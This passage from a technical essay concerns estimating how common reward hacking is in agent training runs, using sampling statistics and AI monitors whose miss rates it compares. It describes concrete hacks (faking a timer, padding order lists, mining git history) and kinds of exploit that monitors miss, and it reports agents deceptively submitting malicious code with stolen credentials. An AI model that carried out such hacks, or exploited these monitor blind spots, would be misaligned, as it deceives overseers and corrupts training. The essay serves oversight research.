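With 300 random reviews, the compromise is as precise as uniform sampling and finds about 25 times as many hacks. The most precise split assigns only 150 reviews to the flagged group.

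The developer can make the estimate more precise by also using the monitor's scores to stratify the unflagged group. With 800 flagged reviews, splitting the other 200 into 59 from the middle band and 141 from the low band reduces the standard error from 0.384 to 0.302 points. With 500 flagged reviews, 147 from the middle band and 353 from the low band, the standard error falls to 0.195 points and reviewers find about 179 hacks. The square-root design is somewhat more precise, with a standard error of 0.169 points, but reviewers find only 82 hacks.

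The 500-review version is a good compromise for a team that needs both to find exploits to repair and to estimate prevalence. But its sample from the low band has about a two-in-three chance of containing no hacks, so the team should report an upper limit on prevalence in that band along with the overall estimate.

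## Position five: let the monitor count and use people to correct it

Under the fifth position, the developer uses the monitor's scores for the whole run as a first estimate of prevalence. People then read a random sample to measure how far off that estimate is, and the developer adds the difference. Statisticians call the result a model-assisted estimate.

### Prediction plus correction

Let f_i be the monitor's prediction for trajectory i. It can be a probability of hacking, or simply 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. As before, Y_i is the human verdict and q_i is the chance of picking the trajectory at any one draw. The estimate is

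p̂ = (1/N) × Σ f_i + (1/n) × Σ (Y_i − f_i) / (N × q_i)

The first sum runs over all N trajectories and the second over the n that people read. Under uniform sampling, N × q_i is 1, so the correction is the average difference between the verdict and the prediction.

A monitor that flags the high band of the example run flags 40,000 of 2,000,000 trajectories, which gives an estimated prevalence of 2.00%. A uniform sample of 1,000 contains on average 20 flagged trajectories, 13 of them honest, and 3 unflagged hacks. Each false alarm adds −1 to the correction, each missed hack adds +1, and the other 984 trajectories add nothing. The average correction is therefore −10 in 1,000, or −1.00 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to the true prevalence of 1.00%.

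The monitor's bias cancels in general. A single draw contributes on average

Σ q_i × (Y_i − f_i) / (N × q_i) = p − mean(f)

to the correction, and adding mean(f) leaves p. The developer doesn't need to know how often the monitor is wrong, or in which direction. If the agent also used a new exploit in 10,000 low-scoring trajectories, the monitor's count wouldn't change, but the correction would rise by 0.50 points on average.

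The proof does require predictions that don't depend on which trajectories people read. If an engineer trains the monitor on the 1,000 verdicts until it reproduces all of them, the differences on those trajectories are zero. The correction is then also zero, and the estimate is the monitor's own count with all its errors. The developer should finalize the predictions before the review, or train the monitor on one part of the sample and measure the correction on another.

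### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

The estimator is much older than language models. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues with adding predictions to the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. Statisticians who study missing data use nearly the same formula, which they call augmented inverse propensity weighting. Here, the missing data are the verdicts on unread trajectories.

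*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to machine learning. Its framework combines a small labelled dataset with many machine-learning predictions and gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the system that made the predictions. It also covers quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average such as prevalence, it reduces to the uniform-sampling version of the formula above, which *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the difference estimator.

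### When flags make the estimate worse

An unbiased correction can still be noisy. Under uniform review, the variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − f divided by n, so the monitor's predictions help only if Y − f varies less than Y.

If the prediction for each trajectory in the example run is its score band's true hack rate (35%, 2.5% or 0.11%), the standard error falls from 0.315 to 0.274 points. Using the raw flags as predictions instead raises it to 0.399, because the flags disagree with the human verdicts in 1.6% of trajectories, while only 1.0% contain hacks. The correction is therefore noisier than a simple count of hacks. Flags reduce the error only if more than about half of them are right, and here 65% are wrong.

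Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by multiplying every prediction by a scaling factor λ, both in the monitor's count and in the correction. The bias cancels for any fixed λ. With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the monitor, and with λ = 1 it takes the predictions at face value. Under uniform review, the variance is

[ Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f) + λ² × Var(f) ] / n

if n is small compared with N. Setting its slope to zero gives the best value, λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f). The exact formula in *PPI++* also divides by 1 + n/N, which is 1.0005 here.

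When flags are 0 or 1, this ratio is the hack rate among flagged trajectories minus the rate among the rest. In the example run it is 35% − 0.3%, or about 0.35. With λ set to this value, each flag counts as about a third of a hack, and the standard error falls to 0.275 points, almost as low as with the band rates. Any λ between 0 and 0.69 gives a smaller error than ignoring the monitor.

The developer has to estimate λ, usually from the same reviews. A uniform sample contains only about 20 flagged trajectories, so the estimate will typically be off by 0.11. This error raises the standard error only to about 0.279. With flags and an estimated λ, the method is essentially post-stratification into flagged and unflagged trajectories.

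Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated estimating an average, using predictions made by adding increasing amounts of noise to the true outcomes. The scaled estimate was essentially never worse than either ignoring the predictions or using them unscaled. The variance formula shows why scaling helps. When the noise is as large as the spread of the outcomes, unscaled predictions don't reduce the variance, but predictions scaled by a half cut it in half.

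### Reviewing where the monitor is likely to be wrong

The developer can also draw trajectories unevenly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine predictions with uneven sampling and derive the best probabilities. The argument is the same as for the square-root rule, except that the error of the prediction replaces the verdict:

q_i ∝ √( expected value of (Y_i − f_i)² )

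People should therefore most often read the trajectories where the monitor's prediction is likely to be furthest from the human verdict. If the monitor assigns a probability of 1 to a trajectory being a hack, and it is one, reading it adds nothing to the estimate.

If the prediction for each trajectory is its band's hack rate, the expected squared error in a band with hack rate p is p(1 − p). The rule then assigns 183 reviews to the high band, 240 to the middle and 577 to the low. The standard error is 0.164 points, compared with 0.169 for weighting with the square-root rule and no predictions.

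The predictions add so little because weighting has already used most of the information in the scores. In the low band, the monitor predicts a 0.11% chance of hacking for every trajectory. When reviewers find a hack there, the correction counts it as 0.9989 instead of 1, so the hack moves the estimate almost as much as it would without the predictions. The low band accounts for 58% of the remaining variance.

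Predictions help more when the monitor can identify hacks with confidence. Suppose a stronger monitor could separate the 14,000 hacks in the high band from the 26,000 honest trajectories without error. With weighting alone, people would still have to sample those hacks to count them, and the standard error would be about 0.154 points. With the model-assisted estimate, the monitor's count could be used for that band and nearly all the reviews could go elsewhere, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.134 points.

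For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler measure of uncertainty, 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest when the predicted probability is 50%. This measure works poorly for rare hacks. When every prediction is below 50%, it is proportional to p, which gives the score-proportional design that performed no better than uniform sampling. In the example run, sampling by this measure has a standard error of 0.315 points even with the band rates as predictions, which is worse than uniform review with the same predictions. Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, as in a defensive mixture, and a half-and-half mixture reduces the error to 0.178 points.

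| Predictions | Choice of reviews | Reviews (high / middle / low) | Expected hacks found | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Uniform | 20 / 80 / 900 | 10 | 0.315 |
| Raw flags | Uniform | 20 / 80 / 900 | 10 | 0.399 |
| Flags × 0.35 | Uniform | 20 / 80 / 900 | 10 | 0.275 |
| Band rates | Uniform | 20 / 80 / 900 | 10 | 0.274 |
| None | Square-root rule | 217 / 232 / 551 | 82 | 0.169 |
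| Band rates | Expected error | 183 / 240 / 577 | 71 | 0.164 |
| Band rates | min(p, 1 − p) | 700 / 200 / 100 | 250 | 0.315 |
| Band rates | Half min(p, 1 − p), half uniform | 360 / 140 / 500 | 130 | 0.178 |

Badly calibrated predictions can also increase the standard error when sampling is uneven. If every band's prediction is 10 points too high, the bias cancels, but the standard error under the square-root allocation rises from 0.165 to 0.278 points, because the weights in any one sample don't add up exactly to the size of the run. Dividing the correction by the actual sum of the weights removes the effect of a constant error. Wang and colleagues do this for statistics built from pairs or larger groups of observations. The same division made the weighted estimate slightly worse without predictions, but it is a sensible precaution when the monitor's scores may all be too high or too low.

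### Tests of active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès tested their method on three datasets that already had true labels, so they could hide the labels and reveal only those the method selected. They compared it with uniform sampling, with and without predictions, and counted how many fewer labels their method needed to reach the same interval width.

In the first test, they estimated what share of Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 election. A model trained on half of a Pew Research Center survey predicted each person's answer from age, education, party and similar facts. The second test used California census data to estimate how income varies with age. The third used protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold to estimate how strongly a chemical modification of proteins is associated with a lack of fixed structure.

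| Test | Labels saved compared with uniform sampling, no predictions | Labels saved compared with uniform sampling, same predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden approval | over 85% | about 25% |
| Trump approval | over 70% | about 25% |
| Age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

The two figures for Biden's approval imply that predictions alone saved about 80% of the labels, so the choice of whom to ask added comparatively little. In the example run, by contrast, the band rates alone save 24% of the reviews, and choosing which trajectories to read then saves 64% of what remains. Predictions help more with approval because it is far more common than hacking and a person's party predicts it well, whereas a low suspicion score barely helps to predict a rare hack. A developer shouldn't expect savings of 80% from adding predictions to a weighted design.

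The intervals are valid because the developer knows every sampling probability and fixes the prediction model beforehand. Each trajectory's contribution then averages to the true prevalence, and over many trajectories the estimate follows a bell curve around that value. In the tests, the 90% intervals contained the true prevalence about 90% of the time.

### Protection against bad uncertainty scores

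Uneven sampling makes estimates less precise when the monitor is confidently wrong, because the few missed hacks that reach the sample carry very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this on the Pew data, where active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling when the predictor was trained on too few examples.

Their remedy is to choose a point between the two designs. On the path they recommend, the sampling probability is

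q_i ∝ (active probability)^(1 − ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ

where ρ = 0 is fully active and ρ = 1 is uniform. The procedure has three steps:

1. People label an initial batch, which counts toward the budget, and the analyst uses it to estimate how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of items.
2. The analyst computes the expected variance for each value of ρ, assuming that the error estimates are themselves wrong in the most harmful way within a set limit.
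3. The analyst picks the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance and draws the rest of the sample with it.

The worst case in the second step has a simple form. If the limit c applies to the root of the summed squared mistakes, the most harmful mistakes fall on the items with the smallest sampling probabilities, and the worst-case variance equals the ordinary one plus a penalty proportional to

c × √( Σ 1/q_i² )

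A large c therefore makes the design closer to uniform sampling. The analyst chooses c by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out parts of the labelled data.

This path suits rare hacks well. When hacks are rare, the min(p, 1 − p) shortcut is proportional to p, so the midpoint between it and uniform sampling is the square-root rule. In the example run, moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = ½ reduces the standard error from 0.315 to 0.165 points.

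Li and colleagues tested the method on the Pew and census data and on three collections of text for which GPT-4o had guessed each label and stated its confidence. One of the text tasks, estimating the share of news headlines that contain misinformation, was the closest of these tests to monitoring an agent. GPT-4o was frequently overconfident, so standard active sampling often gave wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative, and was sometimes much better than both.

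Li and colleagues prove that if the estimated ρ settles on the best value as the data grow, the variance will be no higher than with either uniform or active sampling, and the intervals will remain valid. The guarantee holds for large samples, and they warn that a poorly chosen limit on the mistakes can leave the design too close to uniform or too far from it. Rare hacks make that limit hard to choose. An initial batch of 100 uniform reviews from the example run has a 90% chance of containing no hack from the low band, so the developer would have almost no data on the monitor's errors where they matter most.

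### Updating the design as verdicts arrive

A developer may start without a good monitor, or with one built for earlier exploits. Early human verdicts can then improve both the predictions and the choice of which trajectories people review next. *Needle in a Haystack* argues for this approach when estimating with very rare classes, because an adaptive design can learn better sampling probabilities in stages, while a fixed one may have to keep poor ones.

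In the sequential version of Zrnic and Candès's method, trajectories arrive one at a time, the current model gives each a prediction and a sampling probability, and the model is retrained on each new batch of verdicts. The method also spreads the review budget over the stream so that early cases don't use it all up. In one test on the Pew data, the starting model had seen only ten answers. Active sampling could do worse than uniform sampling if the model wasn't retrained, but with retraining after every 100 answers it needed about 30% fewer labels than uniform sampling for Biden's approval and about 35% fewer for Trump's.

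Retraining is safe here because the prediction and sampling probability for a trajectory depend only on earlier verdicts, so each contribution is still right on average given that history. The sum of the errors is then a martingale, which approximately follows a bell curve if no single term dominates and the model and sampling rule eventually stabilize. An agent in training may break the second condition, because a new exploit can spread suddenly. The estimate for the whole run stays unbiased, but the bell-curve result no longer guarantees the confidence interval's coverage. A developer who waits until the run has finished can avoid much of this problem by processing the trajectories in random order.

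Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measurement*, also retrain the predictor, but they use its predictions only to choose what people label. Each step combines the total among items already labelled with a weighted estimate of the remainder from one new draw:

estimate at step t = total found so far + (new label) / q_t

Each step gives an unbiased estimate as long as every remaining item has some chance of being selected. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to later steps, when the predictor is better. For 1,000 reviews of 2,000,000 trajectories, the recommended weights grow almost exactly as the square root of the step number, so the 900th step counts three times as much as the 100th.

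After labelling 50 of the 1,426 tiles in a photograph of 12,486 birds, Hamilton and colleagues estimated 11,977 birds, plus or minus 1,076. Their harder test was to count roosting birds in data from 11 weather radar stations. After training on 40 labelled days per station, the detector's own count was off by 2.79 times the true number on average, while active measurement was off by 23%. With 200 labelled days, active measurement's error was 6%. They found similar trends when counting malaria-infected cells and damaged buildings.

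These results probably overstate how well the method would work for hacks. Two hundred days is about a quarter of each station's five seasons, while 1,000 reviews cover 0.05% of the example run. Hamilton and colleagues also draw items in proportion to the predicted count, which works well when a tile with a predicted count of 50 birds contains about 50. A trajectory with a predicted hack probability of 0.02 contains either one hack or none, and drawing in proportion to such probabilities reproduces the score-proportional design. A developer who borrows the method should instead draw in proportion to the square root of the prediction.

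The intervals in *Active Measurement* also rest on a martingale argument. In most experiments, their coverage approached the intended level with more labels, so early intervals can be too narrow. Hamilton and colleagues got smaller errors in some settings by estimating the best weights from the data, but this biases the resulting estimate, and the intervals may contain the true value less often than claimed.

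*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the two approaches to estimate a model's error on a test set. The method chooses each new item from everything still unlabelled, as Hamilton and colleagues do, and adds predictions to the estimate, as Zrnic and Candès do. This suits a finished training run better than sampling from a stream, because the developer already has the complete log.

Learning from verdicts can only go so far. *Near-Exponential Savings for Population Mean Estimation with Active Learning* proves a bound on the squared error after N labels that is roughly

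(ν + e^(−cN / log N)) / N

where c is a constant and ν is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The second term, the cost of not yet knowing where the positives are, disappears quickly. The first remains. If the three score bands are all the information available, the best classifier for the example run calls every trajectory honest, because no band has a hack rate above 50%. Its error rate is the prevalence itself, 1%, so the bound promises nothing better than uniform sampling. Only a monitor that can tell individual hacks from honest work would lower it.

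### Intervals when hacks are rare

*Active Statistical Inference*, *Robust Sampling* and *Active Measurement* tested their intervals on surveys, census records, proteins, labelled text and images, but not on reward-hacking data. Their main intervals also rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is poor when hacks are rare.

Even with predictions added, about half of all samples in the example run will still contain no low-band hacks. The correction then removes from the estimate the 2,000 hacks that the monitor correctly predicted in that band. The reported standard error in such a sample is about 0.107 points instead of the true 0.164. The developer should again report an upper limit for the low band. After 577 reviews without a hack, that limit is 0.52%, or 0.47 points of overall prevalence.

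## How many hacks the monitor misses, and how to bound them

The first disagreement is about how many hacks are among the trajectories that a monitor scores as harmless. If there are few, a developer who samples uniformly gives up a lot of precision for little benefit. But the monitor may miss a whole kind of exploit, which the developer can discover only by reviewing trajectories that it didn't flag.

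### METR's labelled transcripts

METR built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to test its own monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench. In 103 of them, the agent hacked its reward without being prompted to. Another 1,505 come from models that METR told to underperform or sabotage the task. Human reviewers confirmed that a further 1,014 were benign. METR presumes that another 8,229 are benign because it neither prompted nor detected misbehaviour in them.

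To find the hacks, METR looked for abnormal scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "fast path", and had models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected hack. The monitors METR tested were language models with a simple prompt. Each read a transcript in pieces and returned a score from 0 to 10.

The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC (also written AUC) of 0.96 for reward hacking, which means a randomly chosen hack has a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign run, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the positives, including 87% for reward hacking. METR chose 5% because its staff could read about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

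With 103 hacks, the exact 95% interval for the 87% runs from about 79% to 93%. The way METR collected the hacks is a bigger limitation. A hack had little chance of entering the test set if it had an ordinary score and no telltale words, and no model recognised it. The 87% therefore applies only to hacks that METR's searches could find, and the monitor probably catches a smaller share of all hacks.

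METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts, or about 490, have the wrong label, and it left all the unreviewed transcripts out of the monitor tests. Some of the errors will involve other behaviours, but if a fifth of them were missed reward hacks, the 103 known examples would nearly double. METR also warns that the frequencies in MALT aren't base rates, because they depend on which tasks can produce abnormal scores and which runs people chose to review. The 103 hacks make up 0.9% of the dataset, which is close to the 1% in the example run only by coincidence.

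### The same accuracy at 1% prevalence

Suppose a monitor flags 85% of the hacks in the example run and 5% of the honest trajectories. It catches 17,000 hacks and misses 3,000. It also flags 99,000 of the 1,980,000 honest trajectories, so only about 15% of the 116,000 flagged trajectories are hacks.

The example run's monitor is slightly less accurate than this. Flagging only the high band catches 70% of the hacks and wrongly flags 1.3% of the honest trajectories. Flagging the middle band as well raises these rates to 90% and 9.2%.

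The AUC is a poor guide to how many hacks the monitor misses, which depends on the lowest scores that hacks receive. METR found that its monitors rarely gave intermediate scores. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead replaced the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick, but o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not mocked any timers.

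A hack with a score of 0 falls in the low band, so reviewing the middle band can't catch it. In the example run, 4,000 of the 6,000 hacks outside the high band are in the middle band. If all 6,000 were in the low band, the standard error with 217, 232 and 551 reviews in the three bands would rise from 0.165 to 0.230 points.

### Other monitors, other hacks

Several studies from 2026 tested different kinds of monitors. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trained a small classifier on trajectories from Terminal Wrench, in which the hacking agents had been told to hack. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B and trained a monitor on the model's internal states. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built HackBench from 169 long machine-learning research trajectories, 41 with natural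 hacks and 128 with hacks a model inserted afterwards. *Hacking or Just Failing?* compared 14 unprompted exploit attempts with 35 honest failures by a small agent matching orders to delivery records.

| Test | Monitor | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, MALT | GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 87% of hacks caught, 5% false positives |
| Belenky and colleagues, reasoning visible | Trained classifier | 83% caught, 5% false positives; AUC 0.947 |
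| Belenky and colleagues, same test set | Language-model judge | 71% caught, 5% false positives; AUC 0.951 |
| Terminal Wrench, reasoning removed | Language-model judges | 44% caught, 5% false positives |
| *Hacking or Just Failing?* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 caught, 1 of 35 honest failures flagged; AUC 0.80 |
| *Hacking or Just Failing?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 14 caught, no honest failures flagged; AUC 0.64 |
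| HackBench | Claude Opus 5 | 73% of hacking commands found, 70% of its picks correct |
| Jiang and colleagues | Internal states and features of the final files | AUC 0.997 between attempts at the same problem |

These results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be ranked. On HackBench, a monitor has to name the exact commands that make up the hack. The median trajectory has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. A monitor that finds one of several commands in a hack has still caught the trajectory, so it may miss a smaller share of trajectories than of commands. Every HackBench trajectory contains a hack, so the benchmark can't show how often a monitor would flag one without a hack.

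The highest figure comes from the narrowest setting, in which Jiang and colleagues studied one 8-billion-parameter agent with at most three rounds of code per problem. In the part of the test set with editable tests, most of the hacks changed those tests. A GPT-5.4 judge assigned most of the labels after reading the final files and the test results, so any shortcut it missed counts as honest work in the evaluation.

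A developer has to measure the monitor's catch rate on the run itself, because dividing the number of flagged hacks by a published catch rate can give the wrong total. In the example run, the true prevalence is 1.00% and the monitor flags 14,000 hacks. Dividing by 87% gives 16,100 hacks, or a prevalence of 0.80%, while dividing by 44% gives 31,800, or 1.59%. Both catch rates come from published tests at the same false positive rate.

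### Misses come in kinds

A monitor that catches 85% of hacks on average might miss a random 15% of the copies of every exploit. Engineers would then see flagged copies of each common exploit and could patch all of those exploits. But the monitor might instead catch some exploits every time and others never, and engineers would then see no sign of the ones it misses, however common they were.

There is some direct evidence for the second pattern. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. One exploit, which none of the monitors' prompts named, was to pad the list with extra orders and complete those. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 scripted examples, even with a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. With the full log, Llama 3.1 8B flagged all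 25 examples and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but its explanations described actions that hadn't happened, so its success may not carry over to other exploits.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench, where agents ran `git log` to find the published fix in a repository's history. Claude Opus 4.6 rated this as unsuspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit.

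Monitors can also accept an agent's own account of its actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. Investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse about 1,300 transcripts and found that it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, but the model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. Two readings by the same model therefore provide much less protection than two independent readings would.

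The evidence on how far monitors depend on the agent's reasoning is mixed. On Terminal Wrench, removing the reasoning cut the language-model judges' catch rate from 62% to 44%. It cut the catch rate of the classifier that Belenky and colleagues trained on full trajectories from 83% to 9%, and a version trained without the reasoning reached 23%. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, though it had few hacks with visible reasoning to test. The hacking agents in Terminal Wrench had instructions to cheat, and an automated rewrite removed explicit references to hacking from their messages. Belenky and colleagues dropped the trajectories where traces remained, about a third of those rewritten, before training, but subtler traces could still make the reasoning look more useful than it would be in an ordinary training run.

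A monitor's training data can also cause it to miss hacks. Jiang and colleagues compared monitors trained to recognise any attempted shortcut with monitors trained only on shortcuts that passed the checker. In environments with editable tests, the second group separated all attempts from honest work with an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65. At 0.13, an attempt usually scores lower than an honest trajectory. In the example run, such a monitor would tend to put the 1,200 failed attempts in the low band.

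Monitors can also miss more in long trajectories. *Hacking or Just Failing?* cites work by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. It also cites a finding that monitors trained on prompted hacks often fail on hacks that arise during reinforcement learning, the kind a developer needs to count.

### Scores change meaning during training

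A suspicion score that is calibrated early in a run may not stay calibrated, even if the monitor remains equally accurate. The table shows this for a monitor that catches 85% of hacks and flags 5% of honest trajectories throughout the run.

| Prevalence at that point in training | Hacks among flagged trajectories | Hacks among unflagged trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.016% |
| 1% | 14.7% | 0.16% |
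| 10% | 65.4% | 1.7% |

When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 10%, the hack rate among unflagged trajectories rises about a hundredfold. A reviewer who finds no hacks among low-scored trajectories from early in the run therefore learns little about the hack rate among those from the end. Hacking rose even more in the LeetCode experiment described under position two than it does in the table.

The agent's behaviour also changes, partly because of the monitor. If the developer gives every flagged hack zero reward, as Xiaomi does for confirmed hacks, training reinforces only the hacks the monitor misses. Exploits it never flags can then spread while the ones it recognises die out, so the catch rate falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

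This doesn't always happen. Jiang and colleagues used their monitor's score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The share of passing solutions that cheated was 82–91% without the penalty and 1–5% with a strong one, and the monitor still separated hacks from honest work accurately as the agent changed. But a monitor that still ranks solutions accurately can become miscalibrated, because the AUC stays the same if every score comes to correspond to a higher hack rate.

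Liu describes a similar problem at YouTube, where the classifier changes between samples. Broad score bands help because fewer videos change bands when engineers retrain the classifier. In a training run, the developer can spread the low-band reviews over the whole run. To use the same scores as predictions in each phase, the developer has to recalibrate them with reviews from that phase.

### No hacks in 551 reviews

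Under the square-root rule, about 54% of samples from the example run contain no low-band hacks, even though the low band gets 551 of the 1,000 reviews. In those samples, the estimate of overall prevalence averages 0.90%, and the reported standard error is typically about 0.104 percentage points instead of the true 0.165. The usual 95% interval contains the true prevalence in only about 79% of those samples and about 89% of all samples.

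The exact upper limit for the low band, calculated as in the rule of three, is 0.54%. The band holds 90% of the run, so its hacks could account for up to 0.49 percentage points of prevalence, or about 9,760 hacks. That is nearly five times the true number, 2,000.

The limit also bounds the share of hacks the monitor catches. Suppose the reviewers find 76 hacks in the high band, 6 in the middle and none in the low. These counts imply about 14,000 hacks in the high band and 4,100 in the middle, while the low band could hold from 0 to 9,760. If we ignore sampling error in the upper two bands, a monitor that flags the high band catches between 50% and 77% of all hacks.

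The limit isn't overcautious. Suppose a new exploit turns 8,000 honest trajectories in the low band into hacks, raising the band's total to 10,000 and the run's prevalence to 1.40%. A sample of 551 from the band would still contain no hacks about 5% of the time. With the 100 reviews that the score-proportional design gives the band, the chance is 57%. Reviewers are more likely to miss the new exploit itself, since a sample may contain only older hacks. They would miss it about 9% of the time with 551 reviews and 64% of the time with 100.

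### Intervals that hold up

Liu simulated data with five strata, similar to YouTube's, and checked how often different 95% intervals contained the true prevalence. Intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 reviews. They tended to be too low, because a stratum with no positives contributes nothing to the estimate. In a simpler example with 1,000 reviews, samples without a positive in the low-risk group had standard errors 40% too small on average, close to the 37% in the example run.

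The Jeffreys interval adds half a positive and half a negative to each stratum. It also contained the truth too rarely in small samples, but for the opposite reason. Adding half a positive to a large stratum with almost no positives pushes the interval too high. The stratified Wilson interval contained the truth slightly more than 95% of the time.

To calculate the stratified Wilson interval, the developer first finds s_h for each stratum, which is the stratum's share of the run times the standard error of its hack rate. These give a reduced multiplier:

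z = 1.96 × √(Σ s_h²) / Σ s_h

The multiplier is below 1.96 because the errors in different strata are unlikely to be large in the same direction at once. The next step is to compute a Wilson interval for each stratum, where p̂ is its observed hack rate and n its number of reviews:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Each overall limit is the average of the corresponding limits for the strata, weighted by their shares of the run. With 76, 6 and 0 hacks, z is about 1.40. The low band's interval then runs from 0 to 0.35%, instead of having no width.

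A more cautious method is to calculate an exact upper limit for each of the three bands at 98.3% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to 5%. The developer can then add the limits, weighted by band size, to get an overall upper limit with at least 95% confidence. This works however rare the hacks are, but the overall limit is loose because it allows for the worst case in every band at once.

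| Method, for 76, 6 and 0 hacks | Overall prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 0.70% to 1.11% |
| Stratified Wilson | 0.73% to 1.47% |
| Exact limits added across bands | at most 1.98% |

The stratified Wilson interval is a sensible choice for the main estimate, with the exact limit for the low band reported beside it. For a claim that prevalence is below some threshold, the sum of exact limits is safer because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation or on a simulation resembling the developer's own run.

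Strata where reviewers find no hacks should be as few as possible. If the developer splits the low band into two halves with about 275 reviews each and finds no hacks in either, adding the two exact limits gives an upper bound of 0.97 percentage points of prevalence, instead of 0.49 for the unsplit band. Liu recommends merging strata that have no positives, but the merged group will need weights if reviewers sampled the strata at different rates.

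### Settling the question for one run

Reviewing a uniform sample of low-scored trajectories is the most direct way to measure how many hacks the monitor misses, but it takes many reviews. If the developer used all 1,000 reviews on the low band and found no hacks, missed hacks in that band could still add up to 0.27 percentage points to overall prevalence. Lowering that limit to 0.10 points would require about 2,700 reviews without a hack. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many missed hacks would change a decision. If the developer would stop the run at a prevalence of 2% but not at 1%, a few hundred reviews without a hack may be enough.

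A second monitor can look for missed hacks across the whole low band, but it needs to work differently from the first. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, a check with two fixed rules caught all 14 known exploits, and adding it to Gemini raised the number caught from 9 to 14 without increasing false alarms. The rules covered only exploits that someone had already described, and they deliberately left out the padded list.

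Comparing groups of trajectories can reveal exploits nobody has named. The Hodoscope program splits trajectories into single actions, has a language model summarise each one without task-specific details, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It highlights areas where one group, such as one model's attempts, has more actions than the others. People read examples from those areas and decide whether they are hacks.

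Zhong and colleagues used it on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a repository, and found that agents could recover the original code from the version history. After the maintainers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three tests, reviewers following the program's order would reach a first hack after about 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. A developer could compare late training steps with early ones in the same way. But an exploit that is equally common in both groups wouldn't stand out, and reaching the first example quickly doesn't show how many others there are.

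It is tempting to estimate the number of missed hacks from the overlap between two monitors. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. If the monitors' misses were independent, the total number of hacks would be roughly

(caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both

Belenky and colleagues report counts that let us test this formula on 167 known hacks. The classifier that could read the agent's reasoning caught 143, the one that couldn't caught 74, and 67 were caught by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 158 hacks. The two monitors together caught 150, so the formula implies that they missed 8, but they actually missed 17. The monitor without access to the reasoning caught 44% of all hacks but only 7 (29%) of the 24 that the other missed, because hacks that are hard for one monitor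 tend to be hard for the other. It also wrongly flagged 43 clean trajectories that the other had passed.

The second monitor's flags are more useful for deciding which low-band trajectories people read. Suppose it flags 36,000 of the band's 1,800,000 trajectories, and these contain half of the band's 2,000 hacks. That would be a better result than in the test by Belenky and colleagues. Neyman allocation would then assign 68 of the 551 low-band reviews to the flagged trajectories and 483 to the rest. The chance of finding no hack in the band would fall from 54% to about 11%, and the overall standard error would fall from 0.165 to 0.146 points. But if the 483 reviews found no hack, the trajectories that neither monitor flagged could still account for up to 0.55 points of prevalence, and only reading more of them at random could lower that limit.

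## Whether the human verdicts can be trusted

Every standard error and interval so far depends on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. Liu makes the same assumption for YouTube and leaves rater accuracy to a later post. But people who review agent trajectories make mistakes, and when hacks are rare, a few mistakes can add more error than a good sampling design removes.

### Hacks that are hard to recognise

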